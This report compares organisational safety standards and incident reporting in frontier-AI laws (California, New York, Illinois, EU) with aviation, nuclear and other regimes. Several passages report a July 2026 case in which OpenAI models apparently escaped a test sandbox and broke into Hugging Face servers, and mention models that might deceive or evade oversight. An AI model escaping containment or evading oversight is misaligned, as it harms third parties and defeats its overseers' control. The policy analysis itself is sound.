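# Organisational Safety Standards and Incident Reporting in the Regulation of AI Developers

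## The two layers and the AI companies they cover

Regulation of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, relies mainly on two layers of rules. Organisational standards govern how a company manages safety, including how it assesses risk, who is responsible for what, what it monitors, how it protects the model from theft and who audits it. Incident-reporting rules require the company to notify an authority of a particular event and describe the facts, the causes and the corrective action. Most statutes in this field contain both layers, and people who argue about "AI safety laws" do not always specify which one they mean. The laws identify frontier developers mostly by the computing power they use in training.

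A company that wants to know how well a new model can hack might test it in a sandbox, a computer environment with no route to outside networks. An organisational standard would require the company to isolate the sandbox and monitor what the model does inside it. A reporting rule would let the company design the sandbox as it liked but require it to notify an authority if the model got out. If an engineer left a network connection open, the company could breach the standard even though nothing happened. It could also comply fully with the reporting rule while running a poor sandbox, as long as it reported every escape. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) recounts a similar case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company.

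Standards are useful because they apply before anything goes wrong. An inspector who finds the open connection can have it closed the same day, before anyone breaks in. This matters a great deal if a technology's first serious accident might also be a very large one. But somebody has to know in advance which arrangements work. A regulator that knows this can specify them in a prescriptive standard. Otherwise, it can use a management-based standard, which requires the company to write its own safety plan and follow it. California's version of such a plan is the frontier AI framework, a published document in which a large developer describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. According to Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to one million dollars per violation.

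The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, contains a simple example of a standard. One of its commitments, analysed in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), requires a company to define and allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This duty applies whether or not the company has had an accident.

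A report comes after the event, so its value depends on what people do with it. The authority may be able to limit damage that is still spreading, and other companies can look for the same weakness in their own systems. The European Commission's notice *AI Act* (2025) lists the aims of one of the EU's reporting duties as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust. New York's legislators instead describe reporting, in the text of their law published by the New York State Senate, as a way for government to monitor effectively whether frontier models develop capabilities that threaten the public. None of this works unless somebody notices the event and it meets the reporting trigger, the legal test for whether a company must report it.

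Some documents that developers send to governments resemble incident reports but belong with the standards, because they describe how a company handles risk in general and are due whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, large developers in California must give the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months.

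### The laws and their reach

Mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI is recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found only two jurisdictions, China and the EU, that had adopted it as of July 2025. Three American states followed within about a year.

| Law | Place | In force | Who it covers | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | California | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Both |
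| RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) | New York | 1 January 2027 | The same two tiers as California | Both |
| SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Illinois | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Developers above both 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Both, with yearly independent audits |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | European Union | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 training operations | Both |

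The operations in the table are the arithmetic steps that computers perform while training a model, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion. Training compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, but a company can estimate it before training starts, when the model's capabilities are still unknown. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that California counts compute from both the initial training run and later fine-tuning, and that the law applies to a company as soon as it starts training a model above the threshold.

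In California, incident reporting rules cover more companies than the main organisational standard does. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones, with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework and follow it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that New York's final law makes the same division. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes an Illinois law that applies only to companies above both the compute and revenue thresholds. The EU sets its compute threshold ten times lower and covers developers regardless of revenue. A start-up with little revenue and one model trained on 3 × 10^25 operations would normally have to meet both sets of requirements if it offered the model in the EU, but neither in any of the three states.

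Few companies are large enough to be subject to every obligation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the number under SB 53 at roughly five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also reported a concern that sharp thresholds might lead a company to keep its training runs just under the compute limit or arrange its business to stay below the revenue limit.

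The frameworks in the American laws cover only very large harms. The Illinois bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. California uses nearly the same definition. The EU's Code has a somewhat different list of risks, which includes harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

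Only the Californian and European rules are binding through the end of 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In Illinois, whistleblower protections and a duty to file disclosures with the state also start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

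The same law firm argues that the three states have together created a de facto national standard, since developers are unlikely to build separate models for separate states. Dougherty (2026), reporting on the Illinois signing, cites lawmakers' estimate that the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law on AI developers.

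### Two reporting duties in the EU

The AI Act contains two easily confused duties to report serious incidents. One, in Article 55, applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the EU's term for frontier models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes this duty, which requires providers to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Code of Practice sets out the duty in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined but is still bound by the Act. Kodama and Chen explain that a company outside the Code must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

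*Article 73* of the EU AI Act covers only systems, meaning products built for use, that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI for uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement and migration control (Annex III), and AI that serves as a safety component in products under existing EU safety law (Annex I). Training compute doesn't affect whether a system is covered. A small firm's tool for sorting job applications can fall under Article 73, and its provider would report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred.

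Read literally, Article 73, which contains this second duty, has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. But the duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, so it cannot bind anyone until the definition of high-risk takes effect. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, without changing the date of Article 73. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reads the law the same way in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for the reporting duty as well.

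Guidance on Article 73 is late too. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 26 September. It took comments until 7 November. Latvijas Banka still listed the document as a draft after the omnibus had become law.

Frontier developers may eventually owe both incident-reporting duties, but until December 2027 only the Article 55 duty applies to them. Under the omnibus, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will in most cases report incidents with that system to the AI Office, which also receives its Article 55 reports.

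### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom wanted regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and a state working group then produced a report on good regulatory practice. Senator Scott Wiener followed SB 1047 with SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

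The Future of Privacy Forum lists the provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 dropped or loosened. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely and to put safety and security protections in place before training began. It would also have required yearly audits by independent assessors and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. SB 53 has no shutdown, pre-training or audit requirements. It allows 15 days for most incident reports and caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

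These cuts fell mainly on the organisational standards. California dropped the requirements for shutdown, pre-training protection and audits, but kept the duty to report incidents, with a longer deadline. Critics had attacked the shutdown rule in particular as technically infeasible and as a barrier to open-source models, which outsiders can download and run themselves. The standards California kept are largely management-based, meaning that the company writes the framework, publishes it and is held accountable for departures from it.

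New York went through a similar contest. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 banned deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which SB 53 never did. Hochul responded with a near-verbatim copy of the Californian law, and legislators then negotiated a few stricter provisions back in. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the final law as weakened, and blames developers' lobbying for the earlier changes to SB 53. The final law also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Still, New York's final law includes the 72-hour deadline that California had dropped, and Illinois has since restored the yearly audit.

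Brookings sets out the case for the lighter approach, which is to start with disclosure, gather evidence about what these companies do and what goes wrong, and then use that evidence to regulate more closely. This is reasonable if useful evidence arrives in time, but much less so if the published documents become boilerplate, a possibility Brookings raises, or if the dangerous events never meet the criteria for reporting.

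The July 2026 break-in deepened the disagreement. In September the sponsors of the three state laws called on the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with verification by independent third parties, because they expected the technology to move faster than governments could. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) focused on the other layer and concluded from the break-in that the law needs better requirements for sharing information.

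Much of this dispute is about facts that the statutes do not settle. Do organisational standards prevent harm, and does it matter whether the regulator or the company writes them? Do incident reports help prevent accidents, or do they mostly record them? Should a company have to report a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, or only events in which someone was hurt? How well did the existing rules work when AI agents broke out of their tests in 2026? If neither layer is enough alone, how should a legislature combine the two for companies whose products change every few months?

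## How AI developers differ from other industries that use both layers

In the United States, airlines, nuclear plants, chemical plants and hospitals already have to organise safety in certain ways and report particular events. Organisations that work with children in the Australian state of Victoria have similar duties. Proposals for AI borrow freely from these regimes, most often from aviation and nuclear power. How much a legislature can safely borrow depends on facts that aren't in the rules, such as how many companies an industry has, how often they harm people, and whether an accident at one company reveals risks at the others.

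### The five regimes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires every American airline to run a safety management system, which is a set of company-wide procedures for finding hazards and checking that the measures against them work. The full rule, eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, requires one accountable executive with control over money and staff to sign the safety policy and take responsibility for the results. The airline must look for hazards whenever it introduces or revises a system. It decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it must check that a proposed control will achieve that level before using it. It must also audit its own operations and give employees a confidential way to report problems. If it finds a hazard that a supplier or another partner could fix, it must tell that company.

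This is a management-based standard, because the airline defines acceptable risk for itself. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), which extended the rule to charter operators, air-tour operators and some manufacturers, justifies the approach by arguing that these companies are closest to the hazards and know the most about their own operations. But the rule supplements a separate set of product rules. An engine maker must already show that dangerous engine failures are sufficiently unlikely. The safety management rule also requires it to ask whether a change in how it designs engines could let a dangerous engine through.

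Aircraft accident reports go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. The eCFR regulation *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires aircraft operators to notify the board of every accident and of certain serious incidents, including flight-control failures that hurt nobody. Operators must also preserve the wreckage and records until the board takes custody of them or releases them.

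Nuclear plants have one regulator for both layers, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its quality assurance rule, Appendix B, covers the design, manufacture, construction and operation of equipment that prevents or limits accidents dangerous to the public, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations. The rule's 18 criteria include design control, purchasing, testing and audits. The people who check quality must be independent enough of cost and schedule to raise problems, and when they find a serious defect, the plant must establish the cause and prevent a repeat. Each plant writes its own quality programme, but the criteria leave it less freedom than the airline rule does.

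Nuclear plants notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of emergencies and many lesser events, under requirements the NRC set up in 1983. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, describes a 2024 case in which a plant's secondary containment, which helps to keep radioactive material in if the core melts, did not function for eight hours. The utility had to notify the NRC even though nothing suggested that a meltdown was coming. The NRC publishes these notifications, and on some days there are none, as in its *Event Notification Report for July 16, 2026* (2026).

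The NRC is now reconsidering both layers. In 2024, its staff proposed in *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* to drop the non-emergency reports that are not important to safety. In July 2026, the commission proposed 17 changes to its reactor rules, and Power Magazine lists quality assurance among the subjects.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has had a process safety management standard for chemical plants since 1992. It applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of a listed dangerous chemical. The owner must analyse how each process could fail, write operating procedures, maintain the equipment, train staff and contractors, and review the safety effects of any change to a process before making it. The owner must also investigate any event that caused a catastrophic release or could have, but keeps the findings on file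 and does not routinely send them to OSHA. Under a 2020 rule, the owner must notify the US Chemical Safety Board, an investigative agency, only of accidental releases that kill or seriously injure someone or cause substantial property damage.

American hospitals need accreditation or a government inspection to be paid by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Most choose accreditation, usually from the Joint Commission, a private non-profit organisation. Its surveyors arrive unannounced, normally at least once every three years, and look at infection control, medicine handling, staff qualifications and how managers deal with safety. Adverse-event reporting is less uniform. Roughly half the states require hospitals to report certain serious events, such as surgery on the wrong patient, usually to the state health department. Reporting such an event to the Joint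 Commission is voluntary, but the hospital is expected to analyse the causes and write a plan to prevent a repeat.

Victoria's Child Safe Standards apply to schools, childcare centres, churches, sports clubs and many other organisations. The 11 current standards cover leadership, recruitment and screening, training, complaints, and the safety of physical and online spaces. A small club can meet them with simpler arrangements than a large school. The state's Reportable Conduct Scheme, which began in 2017, deals with individual adults. When the head of an organisation learns of an allegation, even an unproven one, that a worker or volunteer has abused or seriously neglected a child, the head must notify the state regulator, investigate, and report the findings.

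### The companies and the harms compared

Each of these regimes covers more organisations than California's law, which Brookings estimates applies to five to eight frontier developers. The federal Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *December 2025 U.S. Airline Traffic Data Down 2.6%* (2026) uses reports from 77 American carriers with scheduled flights. The FAA's 2024 extension added about 1,848 charter and commuter operators, 275 of which had a single employee, and 694 air-tour operators. The NRC oversees 95 reactors, according to NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The other three regimes have thousands of members each.

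| Regime | Regulated bodies | Frequency and size of harm | Who is hurt | Tracing the cause | Pace of technical change | Does the same fault recur elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines (US) | 77 scheduled carriers, plus about 2,500 smaller operators | About 50 accidents a year worldwide, few of them fatal; a crash can kill hundreds | Passengers and crew, sometimes people on the ground | Usually possible, with flight recorders and wreckage | Slow; a design flies for decades | Yes, in aircraft of the same type |
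| Nuclear plants (US) | 95 reactors | Severe accidents are extremely rare; the worst could kill thousands | Workers and people living nearby | Usually possible, with instruments and operating logs | Very slow | Sometimes, in plants with similar designs or parts |
| Chemical plants (US) | About 12,000 sites under a closely related federal programme | Around a hundred serious releases a year; most hurt a few people, the worst could kill thousands | Workers first, then neighbours | Usually possible, though fire can destroy evidence | Slow, with frequent modifications | Sometimes, at sites with the same process |
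| Hospitals (US) | About 6,000 | Constant, mostly one patient at a time | Patients | Difficult, because patients are already ill | Moderate | Yes, the same errors happen in many hospitals |
| Child-related organisations (Victoria) | About 50,000 under the standards, about 12,000 under the reporting scheme | More than a thousand reported allegations a year, mostly about one or a few children | Children | Difficult, often with no other witness and a long delay | Little | Yes, if an abuser moves to another organisation |
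| Frontier AI developers | Five to eight under California's law | No catastrophe on the scale of the state laws so far; the worst could kill very many people | Possibly anyone, including people who never used the product | Logs may show what a model did, but often not why | Very fast; new models within months | Yes, in every copy of a model and possibly in rivals' models |

No other row in the table matches the last one, but a legislature could still borrow particular features from different regimes, as some researchers recommend. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a disagreement about how closely AI rules should follow those of other dangerous industries. Some people would transfer existing company-wide control systems with minor adjustments, while others, including Kierans and colleagues, would match each legal instrument to the type of harm it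 handles best. The table favours the second approach, because the regime closest to AI in the size of its worst accident is among the furthest from it in the pace of change.

### Nuclear power: few operators, rare disasters, old designs

Kierans and colleagues regard nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examine. A reactor accident or an AI system acting against its developer's intentions could do more damage than the company responsible could pay for. In both cases, they want discussion of liability to start once the risk is visible, before any harm occurs.

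Ortega reaches a similar view by comparing worst cases. A 1975 study for the NRC estimated that a reactor accident could cause at most 3,000 deaths shortly afterwards and 60,000 more from cancer. Ortega argues that AI could soon cause thousands of deaths within months too, through a biological weapon or an attack on the electricity grid. Ortega therefore considers nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research good templates for an AI incident regime.

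The severity of the worst accident is a reason to want a strict regime, but a regulator can't judge from it whether a company would notice the early signs or whether last year's lesson still applies. A plane crash and a pandemic that starts in a laboratory can both be terrible, but investigators would need quite different powers and skills for each.

Critics of the nuclear analogy also point out that nuclear weapons involve central control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, none of which carries over neatly to AI. Kierans and colleagues reply that their comparison is with civilian power stations, where the disaster is an accidental meltdown. They accept that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison. This is a large concession, because reactor engineers know what a meltdown is and can list its main causes.

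They can also keep using the list, because reactors change slowly. Ortega recounts that after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the NRC started a research programme on fire safety and issued new rules in 1980. Five years was tolerable because the plants that needed the rules were still running, with much the same cables and rooms. An AI rule that took five years to write would arrive after the models that prompted it had gone out of use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model and its surrounding software and users change how they use it.

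The contrast with nuclear power may weaken a little. When he announced the July 2026 proposals, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the commission's regulations had not kept pace with new technologies. The agency pointed to advanced reactor designs that do not fit the existing rules. Still, a new reactor takes years to license and build.

The two industries also differ in when the danger begins. A reactor cannot melt down before it has fuel, so the NRC can finish much of its work before the main danger exists. An AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as happened in July 2026, when the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test. Kierans and colleagues stress that the risks arise during development, when a model could escape control or be stolen. They also expect companies to use their most advanced models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. Regulation that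 applied only from public release would not cover the risks of development and internal use.

Nuclear power shows how closely a regulator can watch a small industry. Each reactor receives thousands of hours of inspection under the NRC's basic programme, according to NEI Magazine. At least two NRC staff have worked permanently at each plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, as Ortega notes. No regulator could do this for 50,000 sports clubs and schools. Eight AI companies would not require too many inspectors, but finding people with the right skills might be difficult.

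### Aviation: one fault in many copies

Aviation is a better guide than nuclear power to the risks of copying one design many times. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, flown by different airlines in different countries, crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The same flight-control software contributed to both crashes, and each airline had bought its aircraft with the fault already in it. Brundage and colleagues use the case mainly as a warning about self-certification, because the FAA had let Boeing certify 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself. The case also illustrates the value of a fast first report. The first crash was a warning about every aircraft of the type, but regulators grounded the fleet only after the second.

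Copies of a frontier model are far more alike than aircraft of the same type. The developer may run a very large number of identical copies at once, so a weakness found in one is present in all of them. Some companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and outsiders can then build their own products on them. Nobody can recall published weights from every computer that holds them, whereas a regulator can ground every 737 MAX because each has a registered owner and needs an airport.

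Copying also happens between companies. Developers read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and sometimes train new models on the output of a rival's models. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may therefore work on another's. The closest equivalent in the airline rule is the duty to warn business partners about a hazard, but it covers only companies that contribute to the airline's own operation, so it would normally exclude a competitor with the same problem.

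The people at risk also differ. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers and employees, and frightens future customers. Brundage and colleagues argue that commercial aviation has long depended on passengers believing that flying is safe, and that this link between profit and safety helps explain the industry's safety record. The harms covered by the AI laws, such as a biological weapons attack, would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developer. Market pressure to prevent these harms is therefore weaker, so aviation's record makes the case for lighter AI rules look somewhat stronger than it is.

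AI also has no equivalent of the certificate that an aircraft design needs before it can carry passengers. The American AI laws rely on organisational standards and reports but do not require a product test. Copying only aviation's safety management rule would therefore leave out much of what protects passengers.

It is also clearer in aviation who is regulated. An airline cannot operate without a certificate, so the FAA knows which airlines it regulates. AI laws identify the companies they cover by training compute, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that this measure is becoming less reliable. A developer can get more capability from a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and combining them. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in one design might take 10^24 in another that does more of its computing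 after training. A developer using the second design would need only a hundredth of the training compute specified in the American thresholds.

### Chemical plants, hospitals and child safety: known hazards and uncertain causes

The chemical standard, like the AI laws, uses a threshold. It applies to a site based on the quantity of a substance held there, which is easy to measure and gives some indication of how bad an accident could be. Training compute serves the same purpose in the AI laws. But chemists know what chlorine does before it reaches a site, whereas a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it.

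Process safety management also requires owners to review a change to a process before they make it, however good the plant's last audit was. This suits AI development better than periodic inspection, because developers revise their models and the surrounding software so often. But AI developers find it harder than chemical engineers to decide which changes matter. An engineer can usually work out which pipes a new valve will affect, whereas a small amount of additional training can alter a model's behaviour in areas that its developer did not think to test.

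Harm is far more common in hospitals than in nuclear plants. Federal inspectors who reviewed Medicare patients' records from October 2018 found that about a quarter of the patients had suffered some harm during their stay. Because harm is so frequent, a hospital can count infections or falls before and after introducing a new procedure and learn something about its effect within months. Medicine is therefore a reasonable model for the ordinary harms of AI products, such as bad medical advice, which may reach many users one at a time. The catastrophes covered by the frontier laws may happen once or never, so medicine is a poor model for them.

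Medicine shares one of AI's worst problems, which is uncertainty about what caused a harm. A patient who dies after a drug error may have been dying anyway. Similarly, if a criminal used a chatbot while planning an attack, investigators would have to judge whether the chatbot supplied anything essential or only repeated what the criminal could have found in a library. The developer might be unable to settle the question even with complete records of the conversation.

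Records are better evidence when a model acts on its own, because they can show each command it ran, but they do not always explain why it behaved as it did. Ortega noted in 2025 that researchers could not reliably extract from a model the reasons for a particular output, and proposed giving investigators some access to the model's internals alongside ordinary testing. A crash investigator has more to work with, since a broken part has a physical history. Even in aviation, though, good evidence does not guarantee a good investigation. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) found that states completed only 63 percent of the accident reports they owed for 2019 to 2023 in line with their treaty obligations, and that the figure for Africa was 19 percent.

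The Victorian scheme is the only one of the five in which the main danger is someone inside the organisation who may deliberately hide what they do. The other four deal mostly with failing equipment and honest mistakes, and people who make honest mistakes can often be persuaded to report them. Abusers will not report themselves, so Victoria places the duty on the head of the organisation, and it begins when an allegation is made. Kierans and colleagues raise the possibility that AI models will develop abilities during training that enable them to deceive or to evade safety measures. If so, a developer would have to treat the absence of visible misbehaviour with some of the same suspicion.

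The comparison with child protection is of limited use because a model can run in thousands of places on the same day. An abuser is one person, whom the state can bar from working with children, and the main danger of recurrence is that he moves to a new employer before anyone finds out. A model also has no career to lose, so a reporting scheme can deter only the people who build and run it.

### What a quiet record can prove

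A natural way to test a safety regime is to count disasters before and after it is introduced, and this more or less works for airlines. IATA counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Over the five years to 2025, the fatal accident rate was one per 5.6 million flights, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012 to 2016. There are also enough airlines to compare groups, such as airlines on and off the register of IATA's audit programme, though a difference between the groups would not by itself prove that auditing caused it.

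Airline statistics are still noisy. Deaths on board rose from 244 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, and two crashes accounted for more than 77 percent of the 2025 total. One year's death toll is a poor measure of whether flying has become more dangerous, so the industry relies on five-year averages and on non-fatal accidents.

With frontier AI the numbers are hopeless. Suppose that ten developers work under a new regime for five years and none of them causes a catastrophe. That makes 50 developer-years. Let *p* be the chance that one developer causes a catastrophe in one year. If *p* is the same throughout and the 50 developer-years are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no catastrophe at all is (1 − *p*)^50. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

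(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

Statisticians approximate this upper bound with the rule of three. After *n* trials without an event, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Here it is 3/50, or 6 percent per developer-year.

If the true rate were 6 percent per developer per year, ten developers would have about a 45 percent chance of producing at least one catastrophe in any given year, yet a run of five quiet years would still occur about one time in 20. The real rate could be far below 6 percent, but five quiet years cannot rule out rates that no government would accept. Lowering the upper bound to 1 percent would take 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 30 years with ten developers. Lowering it to 0.1 percent would take 300 years with ten developers.

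The record is no better at comparing two regimes. If the catastrophe rate were 2 percent per developer-year under weak rules and 1 percent under strong rules, ten developers would go five years without a catastrophe 36 percent of the time under the weak rules and 61 percent of the time under the strong ones. Someone who initially thought either regime equally likely to be in force would, after five years without a catastrophe, be only about 62 percent confident that it was the strong one. A conventional statistical test would need roughly 70 catastrophes in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, which would mean watching ten developers for more than two centuries under each regime.

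Counts of severe harm therefore cannot show that an AI regime works, and they cannot easily show that one has failed. Even under the strong rules in this example, there would be a 39 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. A catastrophe alone would not show that the rules were useless, though an investigation of it might.

All of these figures assume independence, which is doubtful for AI developers. Fifty developer-years count as 50 separate observations only if one company's luck is unrelated to another's. If most developers train their models by similar methods and check them with similar tests, they will share any flaw in those methods. A company that builds on another's model may also inherit its faults.

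Survey statisticians correct for a similar problem when they interview several people from the same household. For groups of *m* members with a correlation of *ρ* between them, they divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If the ten developers in each year are treated as a household with an illustrative correlation of 0.3, the 50 developer-years count as about 13.5 independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 6 percent to about 20 percent. If the developers shared every weakness, so that they all failed together or not at all, the record would amount to five observations and the bound would be 45 percent.

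Correlation between companies' failures affects how a disaster is likely to unfold, as well as the risk calculation. Independent failures would tend to happen one at a time, so the other nine companies could learn from the first. But a shared weakness might cause failures at several companies at once, before anyone had time to report it.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. Five safe years with one generation of models are weak evidence about the safety of a later, much more capable generation. An airline's safety record from last year is useful because the airline will fly mostly the same aircraft next year.

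Nuclear regulators faced a milder version of the same problem. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown, which puts the upper bound on the chance of a meltdown at around 0.075 percent per reactor per year, about one-eightieth of the bound for the ten AI developers. As Ortega describes, the NRC began calculating explicit probabilities for different kinds of failure after the accident, before that record had built up. Engineers trace the sequences of faults that could end in a meltdown and estimate the chance of each step, partly from the histories of pumps, valves and generators, which break down often enough for their failure rates to be measured. AI developers have much less data of this kind about their safeguards. They would also have to allow for the possibility that one unexpected ability in a model defeats several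 safeguards together, in which case multiplying the separate failure rates would make the model look much safer than it is.

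## What organisational standards require of AI developers

California, New York, Illinois and the EU leave most decisions about how to manage dangers to the AI developer, though the EU's Code of Practice leaves noticeably fewer than the state laws do.

### From company plans to detailed orders

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply. A technology-based rule applies to what the company does, for example by requiring it to install a particular device or follow a particular procedure. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule applies to planning, though the company usually has to carry out its plan too.

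A regulator worried about AI models escaping from test environments could use any of the three approaches. It could order every developer to cut its sandboxes off from the internet, a technology-based rule and the plainest kind of prescriptive standard. It could make developers liable whenever a model under test reached an outside network, however that happened. Or it could require each developer to document how it contains models during tests and to follow those procedures.

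Management-based rules vary in how much they specify. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires companies to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways to use less, but they do not have to carry out the resulting plan. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents also relies on company plans, but it lists eight subjects that the operating instructions must cover, including how to restart a process after an emergency shutdown, and requires refresher training at least every three years. Regulators can also combine management-based rules with other types. American meat processors write their own plans for preventing contamination, and the Department of Agriculture adds limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli*.

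Coglianese and Lazer think management-based rules make most sense where the regulator can't easily measure the result it cares about, and where companies differ too much, or change too fast, for one method to suit them all. Frontier AI meets the first condition, since catastrophes are too rare for a regulator to measure safety by counting them. It less clearly meets the second. The few frontier developers work in similar ways, so a single rule might fit all of them this year, but they might change so fast that it fits none of them two years later.

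So the theory favours management-based rules for AI, but with a large proviso about incentives. Coglianese and Lazer set this out in a simple model. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the company's net gain from carrying out the plan, which is negative if the safety measures cost the company more than they bring in. Let *P*₁ be the expected penalty for not planning, and *P*₂ the expected penalty for planning but not carrying out the plan. An expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Once a company has a plan, it will carry it out for financial reasons only if

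*M* > −*P*₂

The loss from acting has to be smaller than the expected penalty for not acting. If *M* is positive, the company will act anyway, and the state only has to enforce the planning. If *M* is negative and the expected gain doesn't cover *C* either, the state has to enforce both the planning and the action. Coglianese and Lazer consider this the most common case.

Enforcing the second stage gives a company a reason to write less in its plan, or to keep quiet about a hazard that would be expensive to fix, because it knows it will have to carry out whatever it writes. A regulator that cannot judge the quality of the planning should therefore expect plans that keep the company's costs down. This problem applies to the American AI laws, which make a developer's own framework binding on it.

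### SB 53, step by step

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, gives ten topics that a large developer's frontier AI framework has to cover:

1. how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice
2. the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. the mitigations it applies in response to those assessments
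4. how it reviews the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. when and how it updates the framework
7. how it secures unreleased model weights against theft or tampering
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
9. the internal governance that ensures all this happens
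10. how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight

The statute requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic but sets no minimum for any of them. It does not set a threshold for dangerous hacking ability, require a certain number of outside tests, or forbid the company to release a model that crosses one of the company's own thresholds. Such limits bind a developer only if it includes them in its description.

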